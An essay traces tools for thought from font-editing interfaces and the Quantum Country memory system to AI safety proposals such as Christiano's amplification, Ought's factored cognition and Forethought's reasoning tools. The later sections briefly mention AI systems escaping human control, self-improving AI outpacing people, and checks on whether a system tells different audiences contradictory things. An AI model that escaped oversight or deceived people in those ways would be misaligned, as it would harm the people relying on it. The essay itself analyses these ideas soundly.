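1. A picture of a letter 64 pixels wide and 64 high has 4,096 pixel values. A neural network, trained on more than 50,000 fonts from the web, learns to draw letters from only 40 numbers. Those 40 numbers act as the font's address.
2. Someone chooses a handful of bold fonts and a handful of ordinary ones.
3. The program averages the addresses in each group and subtracts the ordinary average from the bold one. The difference is the "bolding vector", a direction that leads from ordinary fonts towards bold ones.
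4. To make a new font bolder, the program adds some of the bolding vector to its address, and the network draws the letters at the new address.

If each font were described by two numbers instead of 40, the bold fonts might average (0.8, 0.3) and the ordinary ones (0.2, 0.1), which gives a bolding vector of (0.6, 0.2). If the designer's font is at (0.1, 0.7), adding half the vector moves it to (0.4, 0.8), and adding all of it moves it to (0.7, 0.9). The same method works for any quality the designer can illustrate with examples. She could build a control for serifs, the small feet on letters, by choosing five or ten fonts with serifs and as many without.

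Carter and Nielsen hope that people who use such controls will make the operations part of their own thinking, but they did not test this on designers. They acknowledge that the tool often leaves the tail off a capital Q and that its heaviest letters have rough edges. One direction also may not suit every font, since experts embolden letters with serifs differently from letters without them. More worryingly, in some similar tools for pictures of faces, adding a smile also makes the face look more feminine, because more women than men were smiling in the training pictures. A user who made that operation part of their thinking might also pick up the bias.

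The font tool also has trouble meeting its designers' own standard. The network keeps the space in a bold A open, but the user sees only a decent letter and may never notice the rule behind it. Carter and Nielsen concede that the principle is "merely implicit in the model". A beginner who moves the slider and likes the result has probably outsourced the work, though an expert who compares twenty versions and sees what changes might learn something.

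### The case against "user friendly"

Carter and Nielsen disagree with the common view that an interface should make sense to a beginner immediately. They give an example from 1948, when the physicists Julian Schwinger and Richard Feynman presented rival ways of calculating how light and matter interact. Schwinger used familiar algebra and won instant acclaim, while Feynman's diagrams mystified the audience. The methods were mathematically equivalent, but physicists gradually found the diagrams more powerful, and Schwinger's students eventually seemed at a disadvantage without them. Carter and Nielsen infer that a representation containing new ideas will usually look strange at first, and that people learn little from an interface built entirely from familiar parts.

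Engelbart defended difficult tools because they let skilled people work faster. Carter and Nielsen defend them because the difficulty may come from the ideas a person needs to learn. This is a better argument, but it still relies on a tool that succeeded, Feynman's diagrams. Engelbart's keyset looked strange too, and it never caught on. Physicists put up with the diagrams because they had hard calculations to finish and could see colleagues finishing them sooner.

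### Tools that come out of other work

Matuschak and Nielsen's *How can we develop transformative tools for thought?* (2019) loosely defines a transformative tool as one where a fairly easy change in what people do produces a very large change in what they achieve. They believe that good tools of this kind mostly emerge as by-products of original work on serious problems.

One of their examples is an essay by the computer scientist Peter Norvig about how wealth spreads through a society. He wrote it as a Jupyter notebook, a document that mixes text with code that readers can run. In a simple model of this process, people meet in pairs, pool their money and divide it at random. Norvig's results suggest that the starting distribution of wealth makes little difference in the long run, and a reader who doubts this can change a line or two of code to look for an exception. Norvig wanted to know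 the answer himself, and teaching others was incidental.

Logo, the programming language that Seymour Papert helped create for children, is their example of the opposite. Papert hoped children would absorb ideas from differential geometry by using it, as they would absorb French by living in France. Matuschak and Nielsen know of no professional geometer who uses Logo for research, and Nielsen, who once worked in a closely related field, doubts that learning it would help much with the real subject. They suspect that people who have not done serious work in a subject can't know what a tool for it has to include. (One could answer that Logo might be good for children without being any use to geometers.)

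Matuschak calls what is missing a "serious context of use", a setting in which somebody needs the tool for demanding work of their own. He writes in *Tech industry culture rarely produces transformative tools for thought*, a page of his working notes, that toolmakers usually have no connection to such a setting. Engelbart's laboratory had one in its own daily work, but NLS still suited few people elsewhere. A serious context of use may help make a tool good, but it doesn't ensure that people in other settings will want it.

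Matuschak and Nielsen use the invention of numerals to explain why they think ordinary design methods fall short. In their example, a tax collector in ancient Rome asks a designer for an easier way to add up taxes. The designer interviews mathematicians, watches clerks at work and improves the Roman numerals a little. She is very unlikely to invent Hindu-Arabic numerals, in which a digit's meaning depends on its position. When we add 72 and 83, we use the fact that 2 + 3 = 5. We use the same fact to add 27 and 38, although the 2 and the 3 now stand for tens. This works because of deep properties of arithmetic, so whoever designed the notation had to make mathematical discoveries too.

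They call this process "insight through making". Building a tool leads to a discovery about its subject, the discovery improves the tool, and so on. Matuschak gives a modern example in *Tools for thought: science, design, art, craftsmanship?* (2021). Piotr Wozniak based SuperMemo, the first computer program for spacing out reviews, on nineteenth-century research into forgetting. Using it led him to his own theories of forgetting, which he used to improve the program. Matuschak and Nielsen admitted in 2019 that their own project was not yet producing ideas of that depth.

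### Why companies and universities rarely build them

Matuschak and Nielsen think companies invest too little in tools for thought because a new interface idea costs a lot to find and little to copy. That makes it close to what economists call a public good, which people can use without paying for its creation. Suppose a firm spends $20 million to find a better way of editing drawings, and the idea is worth $100 million to its users. If the firm could charge for half of that value, it would make $30 million in profit. If rivals copy the idea within a year and the firm collects only $10 million, it loses $10 million. In that case the firm would do better not to start, even though the idea would be worth five times its cost to the public.

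Their main example is Adobe, which makes Illustrator and Photoshop. The smaller program Sketch copied many of Illustrator's best features and took some of its market, and then Figma began to take customers from both. Video game companies can afford to invent new interfaces because many games earn most of their money in the first few months, before copies do much harm. Even this can fail. *Threes*, a simple number game, took more than a year to make, but clones appeared within days, and a near-clone called *2048* became far more successful. People may need years to master a tool for thought, however, so its maker can't rely on a few months of sales. Matuschak and Nielsen think patents would help little, since a competitor can copy the core of an idea and vary the details.

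This explains well why few companies build such tools, but not why people ignore the ones that exist. NLS had public funding and still struggled to win users. Software that schedules reviews at growing intervals has been available for decades. Matuschak and Nielsen reported that in 2019 the language app Duolingo claimed 25 million monthly active users. The more flexible programs Anki and SuperMemo had far fewer users than the big consumer apps, although Anki was thriving among medical students. Medical students have an unusually strong reason to persist because they must pass exams on a huge number of facts.

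Universities do not face the same commercial pressure, but in his 2021 essay Matuschak complains that academics run elaborate studies of interfaces so poorly made that few people would choose to use them outside the study. He thinks many important discoveries become possible only when people make a system part of their lives and use it for something that matters to them, and that nobody will do this with a clumsy prototype. His impression is that usability testing improves standard parts, such as search boxes and menus, but rarely leads to anything transformative.

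Matuschak may be right that no usability test would have produced the spreadsheet, but a test can show that newcomers are struggling. A study that follows people for months as they do their own work would meet his objection and also show who gives up, though it would cost much more than an afternoon of laboratory testing.

### Emotion

Matuschak and Nielsen also think that earlier toolmakers paid too little attention to feelings. They admire Grant Sanderson's mathematics videos, on the YouTube channel 3Blue1Brown, for making viewers care about the subject. But Sanderson told them he thinks only a small fraction of viewers gain much detailed understanding. Textbooks contain the details but may give readers little reason to persist. Matuschak and Nielsen proposed a "mnemonic video" to combine the strengths of both, with a narrator who asks questions during the quieter moments and explains why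 they are worth answering.

In 2019 this was only a sketch, but the underlying problem matters for any tool whose benefits arrive late. Someone who reviews a set of questions today may notice no difference for months. Matuschak and Nielsen found that a surprising number of people said they were "repulsed", or something similarly strong, by the idea of spaced review. They reply that nobody has a duty to use it. That is sensible advice for an individual, but it means that many people may never use a tool meant to change how a whole society thinks.

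### "Why not work on AGI instead?"

People often asked Nielsen and Matuschak why they did not work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad abilities like a person's, or on devices that connect a brain to a computer. Nielsen had written a book about neural networks, so he could have worked on AGI. They gave two main reasons. Both alternatives had clear goals, which suited the culture of the technology industry, but tools for thought such as language and writing had emerged from open-ended exploration. AGI was also fashionable and well funded, so they thought one more person would make a much greater difference to tools for thought.

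Nielsen and Matuschak also said it was plausible that tools for thought would matter more than AGI over the next few decades. That now looks much less plausible after seven years of very fast progress in AI. Their argument about one more person's contribution does not depend on that forecast, because a field can matter less overall and still have a greater shortage of people.

Their answer treats AGI as a rival for talent and barely considers it as a danger. In 2017 Carter and Nielsen had even hoped that better ways of thinking might one day speed up the development of AI, in a "virtuous feedback cycle". Someone who fears that AI is already advancing too quickly would count the same effect as a cost. (Nielsen has since written about AI risk.)

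### How Quantum Country works

Matuschak and Nielsen built a website called Quantum Country as a prototype of a "mnemonic medium", a text with built-in review questions that return at growing intervals. They chose a hard subject, quantum computing, because they believed that learners often get stuck on the basics without realising it. A newcomer meets many unfamiliar terms and symbols and must remember them to follow the rest of the text. Matuschak and Nielsen compare this to trying to write a sonnet in French with a vocabulary of 200 words, where the poet may blame her choice of theme for difficulties caused by her small vocabulary.

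The introductory essay contains 112 questions, which readers answer as they read. For example, a reader might have to give the number of dimensions in the state space of a qubit, the quantum counterpart of an ordinary bit. (The answer is two.) She thinks of an answer, reveals the correct one and marks whether she remembered it. A few days later she gets an email inviting her to a review session.

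If she answers a question correctly every time and a month has 30 days, the schedule would look like this. Matuschak and Nielsen do not state the two-month interval, but it is the natural step between one month and four.

| Review | Day | Wait before the next review |
|---|---|---|
| While reading | 0 | 5 days |
| Second | 5 | 2 weeks |
| Third | 19 | 1 month |
| Fourth | 49 | 2 months |
| Fifth | 109 | 4 months |

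The sixth review would fall on day 229. If she forgot the answer on day 19, the wait would drop one level, from two weeks to five days, and she would see the question again on day 24. Each review takes a few seconds, so a question she finds easy takes well under two minutes in total over the first seven months.

In most earlier systems of this kind, users wrote their own questions. Nielsen had argued that they had to, because writing a question is part of understanding the material. In Quantum Country, experts write the questions. Early feedback suggested this worked adequately, perhaps because most people write poor questions. Having experts write them also spares readers one of the chores that discouraged people from using gIBIS.

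### What the figures show

Six months after the essay's release, 195 people had shown that they could remember at least 80 per cent of its 112 questions after a month's gap. This is good evidence that some people will keep using a demanding tool with delayed benefits. It is much weaker evidence of how many will, because Matuschak and Nielsen don't report how many people started. If 400 people had begun the essay in earnest, nearly half would have succeeded, compared with about 1 per cent if 20,000 had.

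Nielsen and Matuschak measure memory by "demonstrated retention", the longest gap between two reviews of a question after which a reader still got the answer right. By the time readers had reviewed every question six times, most had a total demonstrated retention of about 6,000 days, or roughly 54 days per question. The reviews typically took about 95 minutes in total, or around eight or nine seconds per question each time, on top of about four hours of reading.

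After one round of reviews, the average had been just over two days. The steep rise from 2 days to 54 encouraged Matuschak and Nielsen because it suggests that each extra minute of review is worth more than the last. But the schedule causes part of the rise. A reader who has to review a question after three days can't show that she would have remembered it for thirty. Matuschak and Nielsen acknowledged that if the first review had come after two months and readers had still remembered, the graph would have started high and shown no exponential curve.

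The later figures also cover only readers who chose to read a technical essay on quantum computing, created an account and came back at least six times. Those who found the questions tedious, or kept getting them wrong, probably left before the sixth round and so aren't counted in the average. We can't infer from that average how well an ordinary student or civil servant would do.

Matuschak and Nielsen also ran a small experiment, under an earlier schedule with more frequent reviews. For eight of the questions, they made 25 readers wait at least two weeks before the first review after reading, while 16 others reviewed them as usual.

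| Group | Correct while reading | Correct after about two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual reviews (16 readers) | 89% | 96% |
| Delayed reviews (25 readers) | 91% | 87% |

The reviews probably helped. The groups ended nine percentage points apart, and with margins of error of three and five points, their ranges do not overlap. But nine points is less than one question out of eight. The delayed group's drop from 91 to 87 per cent could easily be chance, so these readers had forgotten very little after two weeks without review. Both groups were still reviewing the other questions, some of which covered similar ground, so the experiment may understate the benefit of reviews. Matuschak and Nielsen called it informal and expected larger effects over longer periods.

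Matuschak later returned to the data in letters to his research funders, including one titled *Quantum Country's suspiciously flat forgetting curves*. A forgetting curve shows how much people remember as time passes after they last saw something. If the curve is nearly flat over some period, readers who wait longer remember about as much as those who come back early, so early reviews help less than the basic theory suggests. A nearly flat curve fits the small drop in the experiment. A better schedule might then include fewer reviews.

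Testing whether the tool improves thinking would require a different experiment, such as randomly assigning half the readers to the same essay without the questions, waiting six months and giving everybody new problems to solve. Quantum Country tested people on the questions they had practised, and some of them may have learned to recognise the wording. The evidence about understanding comes from readers' comments. One man expected to get lost ten minutes into a seminar on quantum computing but followed it for 40 or 45 minutes. Another reader, who already had a doctorate in the field, said the questions had significantly improved their understanding. These reports are encouraging, but they come from people who liked the tool enough to write in, and nobody knows how the same people would have done with a good textbook.

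### Orbit and the later lessons

After Quantum Country, Matuschak developed Orbit, which he describes as a platform for experiments with memory systems, to extend the mnemonic medium beyond one website. Other authors would have to write good questions as well as good prose, and Matuschak found that the two skills were closely connected. This is another case of Grudin's imbalance, because the extra work falls on authors. Matuschak also redesigned the medium to give readers more control. It is reasonable to ask readers of an introduction to a subject to remember nearly everything in it, but someone who reads an article for one idea will not want a hundred questions.

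The titles and subtitles of his later letters show that he became less sure memory was the main obstacle. One, on reading comprehension, is subtitled "Memory failures are often not the root problem", and another, on problem-solving practice, refers to difficulties in transferring knowledge. A student may remember what a matrix is and still not know when to use one. This weakens the original argument for Quantum Country, although it is still hard to follow a proof without knowing the symbols.

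Nielsen's thinking also changed. *Building a better memory system* (Nielsen, 2022) lists a few dozen possible improvements, most of which he expects to work poorly. In *How to make memory systems widespread?* (2023), which Matuschak summarises in his working notes, Nielsen compares using a memory system to yoga, basketball or dance, which people have refined and handed on over decades or centuries. He thinks that memory systems will spread when their users develop better practices that others can learn, and he considers this more important than a new product or a better interface. Engelbart had made much the same claim about methods and training.

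In notes that refer to a conversation with Nielsen in November 2022, Matuschak writes that he had been "quite wrong" to look for general findings by aggregating large groups of people. He took up Nielsen's question of what a memory system would look like for a driven, creative person who was already expert with it. Designing for such a person might well lead to a better tool, because they can show what is possible. But it also makes the evidence harder to apply to anyone else, since a brilliant and determined user will benefit from almost any system.

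Matuschak (2024) starts *How Might We Learn?* with what people tell him about the times when they grew most. They often describe a startup or research project that meant a lot to them, where they learned a great deal although learning was not the aim. He had earlier said that toolmakers need a serious context of use, and here he makes a similar point about learners. The stories are not a fair sample, because people remember their exciting projects better than the dull courses that prepared them. But they help explain why a reader with no project of her own might stop answering review emails.

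Matuschak also came to think that the area was not yet a real field. In *Ratcheting progress in tools for thought*, he argues that a field needs a growing body of shared knowledge and methods, so that each project can build on the last. Individuals had contributed powerful ideas, but the work did not accumulate. Such a small group of researchers is also vulnerable when one of them moves on. In a copy of his homepage on another website, Matuschak writes that as of late 2025 he is on "para-academic leave" and helping to make Pico, which he calls "a conservatory for human attention". An undated copy from his own site mentions neither and describes him as a crowdfunded independent researcher, possibly because it is older.

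### The wrong standard

Mark Bernstein, who makes the note-taking program Tinderbox, objects to the 2019 essay's opening complaint that computers have not been nearly as transformative as language and writing. In a short response with the same title as the essay, he calls language and writing the wrong standard, one that even Engelbart did not claim to meet. He thinks an invention as powerful as language would carry us past the "singularity", after which superhuman minds might make the decisions and might not solve our problems the way we would like. He suggests aiming for tools as transformative as bookkeeping or library shelving.

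Bernstein's standard is easier to test. One can check whether a business with better bookkeeping catches more errors, but nobody knows how to tell within five years whether a program will rival writing. He is less convincing about Engelbart, who described thinking with computers as the next stage after spoken symbols and writing. That is close to the comparison Bernstein rejects. Matuschak and Nielsen also apply a lower standard than the opening of their essay suggests, since near the end they count Photoshop and the drafting program AutoCAD as transformative tools.

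Bernstein's other, more damaging complaint is that the essay seems to leave out people who had worked on such tools for years, including Ted Nelson, Frank Shipman, Catherine Marshall and himself. He also says that, in his experience, meaningful work does not happen mainly in big companies like Adobe, though he admits that people would expect him to say so. Matuschak and Nielsen argue that humanity "just hasn't really tried very hard yet". If these researchers count, people had been trying for decades, and some of the slow progress came from users who would not do what the tools required, a reluctance that Shipman and Marshall had studied. Bernstein does praise the essay's emphasis on emotion and its claim that tools should develop alongside deep, original creative work.

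After the essay, the phrase "tools for thought" came to mean just the note-taking apps that Appleton complains about. Venture capital firms began to use it as a category in their databases, and apps such as Roam Research put it on their websites. As she describes it, the apps' promise is that people who write and link notes will experience "a kind of emergent wisdom". Commercial incentives may explain some of this narrowing. It is hard to charge for a better way of thinking, but a company can charge every month for a place to keep notes, and customers with thousands of notes in one app will hesitate to leave.

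Matuschak and Nielsen had meant something much broader, and their essay discusses numerals, videos and runnable books. Matuschak may still have contributed to the fashion. In *What's top of mind*, a page of his working notes, he describes writing "evergreen" notes, which people revise and connect over time, as a fundamental unit of knowledge work. Readers could copy that habit in an afternoon with one of the new apps, but following the essay's advice to do original work on a serious problem might take them years.

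## How did the augmentation idea reach AI safety?

People who worry about AI risk have been reading Engelbart since at least 2008, but there is little evidence that he influenced the reasoning tools they now propose. Those proposals draw more visibly on research into forecasting and the supervision of AI systems. Citations and explicit credit are better evidence of influence than resemblance is, though someone who worked on both augmentation and AI safety could have brought ideas from one to the other without citing anyone.

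### Should people become cleverer before machines do?

In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. A machine might become more intelligent than its makers, or people and computers might become so closely joined that the combination was superhuman. Vinge called the second route "intelligence amplification" and thought it was probably easier, because the human brain had already solved the hardest problems. Some of the projects he suggested resembled Licklider's ideas, such as letting mixed teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments.

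Vinge had hoped that amplification would be clearly safer than AI, but he could not convince himself that it was. He feared that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", because evolution has left people inclined to treat competition as deadly. His vocabulary resembles Ashby's and Licklider's, but other writers had used the same words for decades, so any influence may have been indirect.

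Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later proposed Arbital, doubted that enhanced humans would arrive before AI. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he compared enhancing the brain to turning a living bird into a jumbo jet by small changes without killing it, and argued that building the jet from scratch would be easier. He was discussing changes to the brain, which is a different project from Engelbart's. He has since come to favour biological enhancement, combined with a halt to developing more powerful AI.

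The clearest documented link to Engelbart comes from the same year. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were debating whether a single AI project could improve itself so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world. Hanson imagined a company whose tools all helped to improve one another, and in the blog post *Engelbart as UberTool?* he named Engelbart as the person he knew who had come closest to trying this. Engelbart had foreseen much of what computers would become, and his staff used their own tools every day, yet his laboratory never got far ahead of everyone else. Hanson took this as a reason to doubt that a small AI project would do so.

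Yudkowsky answered in *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*. He argued that the mouse and the screen improved only a small part of how people invent things. The brain still did most of the inventing, and Engelbart's tools could not redesign it, so the gains did not build on themselves. He argued that an AI that rewrote its own methods of thinking would not have this limit.

Engelbart's laboratory entered the AI safety debate as evidence about how fast improvement can compound, and neither man proposed reviving it. Yudkowsky's reply uses the same reasoning that explains why a faster clerk could have helped Licklider only so much. If he was right, people with excellent tools will not keep pace for long with an AI that can improve every part of itself. The tools would matter mostly before such a system exists, which is when Forethought wants people to use them.

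### Amplification and factored cognition

Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, was trying to solve a problem with training models on people's ratings of their answers. This method works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones, and they often can't when the question is, for example, whether an economic policy will work over twenty years.

Christiano's proposal, from about 2016, starts with a model that imitates a person who answers questions in, say, ten minutes. The person then gets five copies of the model as assistants. She splits a harder question into parts, gives each part to an assistant and combines the results, so the answer contains an hour of work, ten minutes from each of six workers. Christiano called this step "amplification". The developers then train a new model to produce the combined answer directly, which he called "distillation". In the next round,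 she has five copies of the new model, each of which does the work of six, so the answer contains about five hours of work by the equivalent of 31 workers.

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tried this on simple computational tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The models learned to solve them without seeing correct answers to the full problems. But a short program, written with a method for dividing each task, took the place of the human. The experiment showed that the training could work when good ways of splitting a problem are available, and did not test whether people can find them for questions about policy.

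Ought, a nonprofit research organisation founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller, studied that assumption with human participants. It used the term "factored cognition" for breaking a hard question into parts that people or models answer separately, with little information about the other parts. In one series of experiments, programmers took turns working on the same puzzle for ten minutes each and left notes for the next person.

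Suppose someone wants to know whether vitamin D prevents colds. One worker finds 30 trials. Others each look at one trial and report how many people took part, what dose they received, whether there was a control group, and how many caught colds. A last worker combines these 120 answers without reading any of the trials in full.

If each small answer has a 99 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 120 are right is about 30 per cent. An occasional error hardly matters for this question, because one mistaken sample size among 30 trials will rarely change the conclusion. But a mathematical proof with 120 steps would probably fail at the same error rate, since a single wrong step can invalidate it. The method also works badly when a worker needs the wider context to notice a problem, such as two of the trials reporting on the same patients.

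Ought went on to build a research assistant, Elicit, that resembles the vitamin D example. Elicit finds papers on a question and uses language models to fill a table with answers to smaller questions about each paper. Ought described this as a way to supervise a model's process, since users could inspect each step instead of trusting a finished answer. Elicit became a separate company in 2023.

Christiano's influence on Ought, and through it on Elicit, is documented. The connection with Engelbart is only a resemblance, and the purposes differ. Engelbart wanted the architect to end up with the whole design in his head. In Christiano's scheme, nobody needs to understand the whole answer, and the amplified person's main role is to train a better machine. Elicit comes closer to augmentation because its user can open the papers and check the table.

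### Thinking with a language model

*Cyborgism*, which Nicholas Kees Dupuis and the pseudonymous researcher janus published on LessWrong in February 2023, proposed using language models to make human alignment researchers much more capable while keeping them in charge of the thinking. Dupuis and janus thought this would be safer than OpenAI's plan to have AI systems do much of the research themselves.

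They preferred base models, which are trained only to continue text, not to act as assistants. A base model can produce a surprisingly wide range of ideas, but it drifts off topic and has no settled aims of its own, so the user supplies the aims and the judgement. Loom, a program janus built, displays the text as a tree. At any point, the model can write several continuations. The researcher picks one, perhaps edits a sentence, and asks for more from there. She can return to an abandoned branch later.

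Users need practice to learn what kind of opening leads the model towards useful material and to recognise when it is starting to drift. The proposal is therefore closer to Engelbart's idea of trained users than anything else in this history. As in his laboratory, the people who built the tool also used it for their own research. But Dupuis and janus argued from the peculiarities of language models, and their case does not depend on Engelbart's framework, so this too is only a resemblance. They drew on their own experience and did not measure whether the tool improved research. They also worried that the same methods would help people who were trying to make AI more powerful, a danger Engelbart had no reason to consider.

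### The agendas since 2024

Lukas Finnveden's essay for Forethought in August 2024 gave the area much of its present shape. He wanted important decisions to rest on informed and unbiased beliefs, whether people or AI systems make them. He divided the work into technical and social projects. The technical projects would improve AI systems' skill at tasks such as forecasting and policy analysis relative to their other abilities. The social projects would help people place the right amount of trust in what AI systems discover. For instance, independent evaluators could check whether a system contradicts itself when it talks to different audiences, or whether people do worse on questions about a subject after discussing it with the system.

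Finnveden favoured technical projects that would stay useful as models improved and that companies had little reason to undertake. One was to have AI generate and resolve large numbers of forecasting questions. Another was to test which arguments and ways of splitting up a question help people reach the truth when the answer is hard to verify. He linked the second project to "scalable oversight", the supervision of AI systems on work that people cannot easily check. Christiano and Ought were working on that problem, and the link Finnveden drew is the best evidence in writing of how their ideas reached the reasoning-tools agenda. He also argued for starting early, because people may happily invest in a new method while they expect it to confirm their beliefs, but oppose it once they learn that it won't.

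The Future of Life Foundation tried to turn such ideas into prototypes through a fellowship that ran from 14 July to 3 October 2025. It offered a stipend of $25,000 to $50,000 and a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. The foundation described the programme as between a research fellowship and a startup incubator. Fellows would build pilot versions of tools that help people follow events, make decisions they stand behind and act together, then present them to possible funders. The foundation's job listing, *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship*, invited entrepreneurs, people early in their careers and established professionals.

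Forethought published its sketch of tools for collective epistemics on 25 December 2025 and the overview of the whole series on 5 February 2026. The series aims to help people picture the technology and to encourage somebody to build it. The overview lists 19 technologies in five groups.

| Group | What the tools would do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Collective epistemics | Show what is trustworthy and reward honesty | A record of how often a public figure has been right on a topic; tracing a claim to its origin |
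| "Angels-on-the-shoulder" | Help one person decide well in the moment | Automated briefings; a warning before someone does a thing they may regret |
| Strategic awareness | Show what is going on and what may follow | Forecasts on request; scenario planning; automated analysis of public sources |
| Coordination | Help groups agree | Finding points of consensus quickly; negotiation by software on each party's behalf |
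| Assurance and privacy | Let people rely on agreements without revealing secrets | Cheap arbitration; confidential monitoring |

The last two groups go well beyond tools for thought. Suppose two companies each agree to limit the size of their training runs, but neither will let the other inspect its computers. A monitoring system that both trust could check the private records and report only whether each company had kept to the limit. This wouldn't improve anyone's reasoning, but it would let each company rely on a promise it would otherwise have to doubt.

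In *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*, Ben Goldhaber and Oly Sourbut propose a shared record of where claims come from and what people have said against them. They call it an "epistemic stack", and many of these tools would depend on it. They thought 2026 could be the year it gained real traction. Both work at the Future of Life Foundation but wrote in their personal capacities.

One of the residents with the failing boiler might read in a newspaper that heat pumps halve heating bills. The lowest layer of the stack would record who took the original measurements and when. The next would link the newspaper's claim to the study it relied on, the data behind the study, and replies such as a survey of older buildings that found much smaller savings. In the top layer, the resident's own software would weigh this evidence for her purposes. Goldhaber and Sourbut think earlier systems failed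 to scale partly because they required everyone to use explicit probabilities or one set of rules. In their design, the shared record contains the links, and each reader decides whom to trust.

The layer of claims and replies closely resembles the issues, positions and arguments of IBIS. The main differences are that language models would do the clerical work and that one person's investigation would be stored for others to reuse. Goldhaber and Sourbut expect the record to be hard to manipulate, because a partisan who denies a claim only adds another entry. They admit that someone still has to summarise the entries and can reintroduce bias in doing so. They also have "a long list of cautionary tales" about earlier projects, which they promise to discuss later in their series.

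A newer proposal, *AI for Cultural Enlightenment*, began as a 2026 talk at the London Initiative for Safe AI. The speaker accepts Forethought's sketches but wants to widen the research to include psychology, sociology and the history of earlier enlightenments. A tool that helps people find the truth is hard to recommend to people whose standards of evidence are too poor for them to recognise that it works. Cultural changes would therefore have to support the tools, which would in turn support further cultural changes. This resembles Engelbart's co-evolution of tools and practices, but the forerunners the speaker names are Yudkowsky, the philosopher William MacAskill and Pollock, who used the phrase "Second Renaissance".

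### What the citations show

Finnveden's list of previous work, which he calls incomplete, contains his own earlier post, an interview about government and society after AGI, research on forecasting with language models, and two warnings about AI persuasion. Nobody on the list is known for work on augmentation. Forethought doesn't mention Licklider, Engelbart, Matuschak or Nielsen in the main text of its series overview or its collective-epistemics sketch. Neither do Goldhaber and Sourbut in the main text of their essay, though they mention Wikipedia, Community Notes and a reform movement in scientific publishing.

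Short pieces meant to attract builders often leave out the history, so the missing names are weak evidence of ignorance. The acknowledgements are more informative. Forethought thanks Stuhlmüller, Goldhaber and Finnveden for their input on the series, along with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the site that took over Arbital's articles. The series therefore had advice from people with direct experience of Ought and close knowledge of what became of Arbital, though the acknowledgements don't record what each person contributed. They don't mention Matuschak or Nielsen.

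Unlike most people who propose such tools, Joshua Levy openly bases his argument on Engelbart's ideas in *Linters for Thought* (Levy, 2025). He met Engelbart in the 2000s as a young researcher at SRI and considers him a key inspiration. His footnotes cite Engelbart's 1962 report and Matuschak and Nielsen's 2019 essay. He thinks the billions that companies now spend on training models should be accompanied by spending on human thought and collaboration.

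A linter is a program that flags likely mistakes in computer code before anyone runs it. Stephen Johnson wrote the first one at Bell Labs in 1978. Levy thinks linters are powerful because attention is the scarcest resource when solving a hard problem, and each small error caught automatically leaves more of it for the problem. He wants similar software for prose. One kind would search for evidence on each factual statement, highlight inconsistencies and rank them by explicit rules about credibility. Another would mark gaps in the logic. He has built early prototypes, including one that scores a text on 12 qualities such as clarity and rigour.

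This is very close to Forethought's rhetoric highlighting, although Levy doesn't mention the fellowship or catastrophic risk from AI in his draft. He began with Engelbart's ideas and wanted to improve knowledge work, while Forethought was responding to the danger of advanced AI.

Levy's engineering background also led him to a useful objection to factored cognition. He distinguishes exact procedures, such as a spreadsheet's calculation of monthly revenue, from inexact ones, such as deciding how to answer an unhappy customer. Engineers can chain exact procedures together and still get an exact result, but if they chain inexact ones carelessly, the result is often useless because every step has its own odd cases. Levy concludes that someone must either keep watching an automated chain of judgements or do the hard work of making particular steps exact. The epistemic stack would have the same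 difficulty wherever a model has to judge what a source supports.

### Matuschak and Nielsen on the dangers of AI

Some people and ideas also moved from tools for thought into the debate about AI risk. Shan Carter wrote the 2017 essay on augmentation with Nielsen, and it appeared in *Distill*, a journal Carter edited with Chris Olah. In 2018, Carter, Olah and other researchers published *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, on interfaces that help people see what a neural network has detected in an image. Olah later co-founded Anthropic and leads its research on the inner workings of models. These personal links are well documented, but they led to tools for inspecting AI systems, and the agendas for public reasoning came from elsewhere.

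In *Ethics of AI-based invention* (2023), Matuschak asked whether he, as an inventor of interfaces, should be building on large language models at all, given the harm that AI might do. What one designer pays for access to a model is trivial, but a striking new use for the model could matter much more, because it attracts customers and investment to the companies that train these models. Matuschak and Nielsen had already argued that interface ideas are cheap to copy, so an inventor would have little control over what happened next.

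Forethought expects companies to build most of these tools anyway, which is somewhat reassuring. If an inventor brings a tool forward by only three months, she also brings forward the extra demand for AI by only three months. But so short a head start also limits the good she can do. To justify the work, she has to believe that three months of better reasoning are worth more than three months of extra demand for AI. Whether they are depends on what the tool is and who uses it.

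Nielsen raised a deeper problem in *ASI existential risk: reconsidering alignment as a goal* (2025). He thinks the power that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would give people is dangerous even if the system obeys them, whereas many safety researchers focus on whether it would escape human control. A deep understanding of how the world works can be used for good or bad purposes. Physicists who understood the nucleus could build reactors and bombs, and a system that understood biology far better than we do could help someone design a cure or a plague. He also warns that research to make AI systems obedient speeds up their development by making them more attractive products.

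If understanding can be dangerous, a tool for thought can be unsafe even when a person is in charge of it. By contrast, the hope in 2017 was that better thinking might accelerate AI in a virtuous cycle.

Finnveden had offered a partial answer the year before. He distinguished "understanding" from "building" and suspected, without being confident, that it would be good for AI to get better at understanding relative to building. His examples of understanding were forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, and his examples of building were writing code, developing AI, doing biological research and making robots. He thought the two call for somewhat different methods. A builder usually finds out soon whether a design works, can often model it precisely, and can work on one specialised part at a time, whereas someone trying to predict a war has to combine messy evidence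 from many fields and correct for political bias.

Finnveden and Nielsen disagree less than they appear to. Nielsen's most worrying examples come from physics and biology, which Finnveden would mostly count as building. A designer who accepted both arguments might work on a tool for comparing treaties and avoid one for planning laboratory experiments. But some tools would not fit this division. A tool that forecasts political events very accurately would help a government prevent a coup and also help the people planning it. A general research assistant such as Elicit can summarise papers on virology as easily as papers on arms control.

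### A tool for a transition

Engelbart wanted to raise people's capability in general and expected the work to continue indefinitely. The current agendas have a nearer goal, which is to help people get through the transition to advanced AI safely. Nobody before the 2020s had to judge a note-taking system or an argument map by whether it helped with that. Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* expresses the hope that a saner world would have "a better shot at handling the transition to more advanced AI systems". The Future of Life Foundation said its area "could be decisive in averting existential risk".

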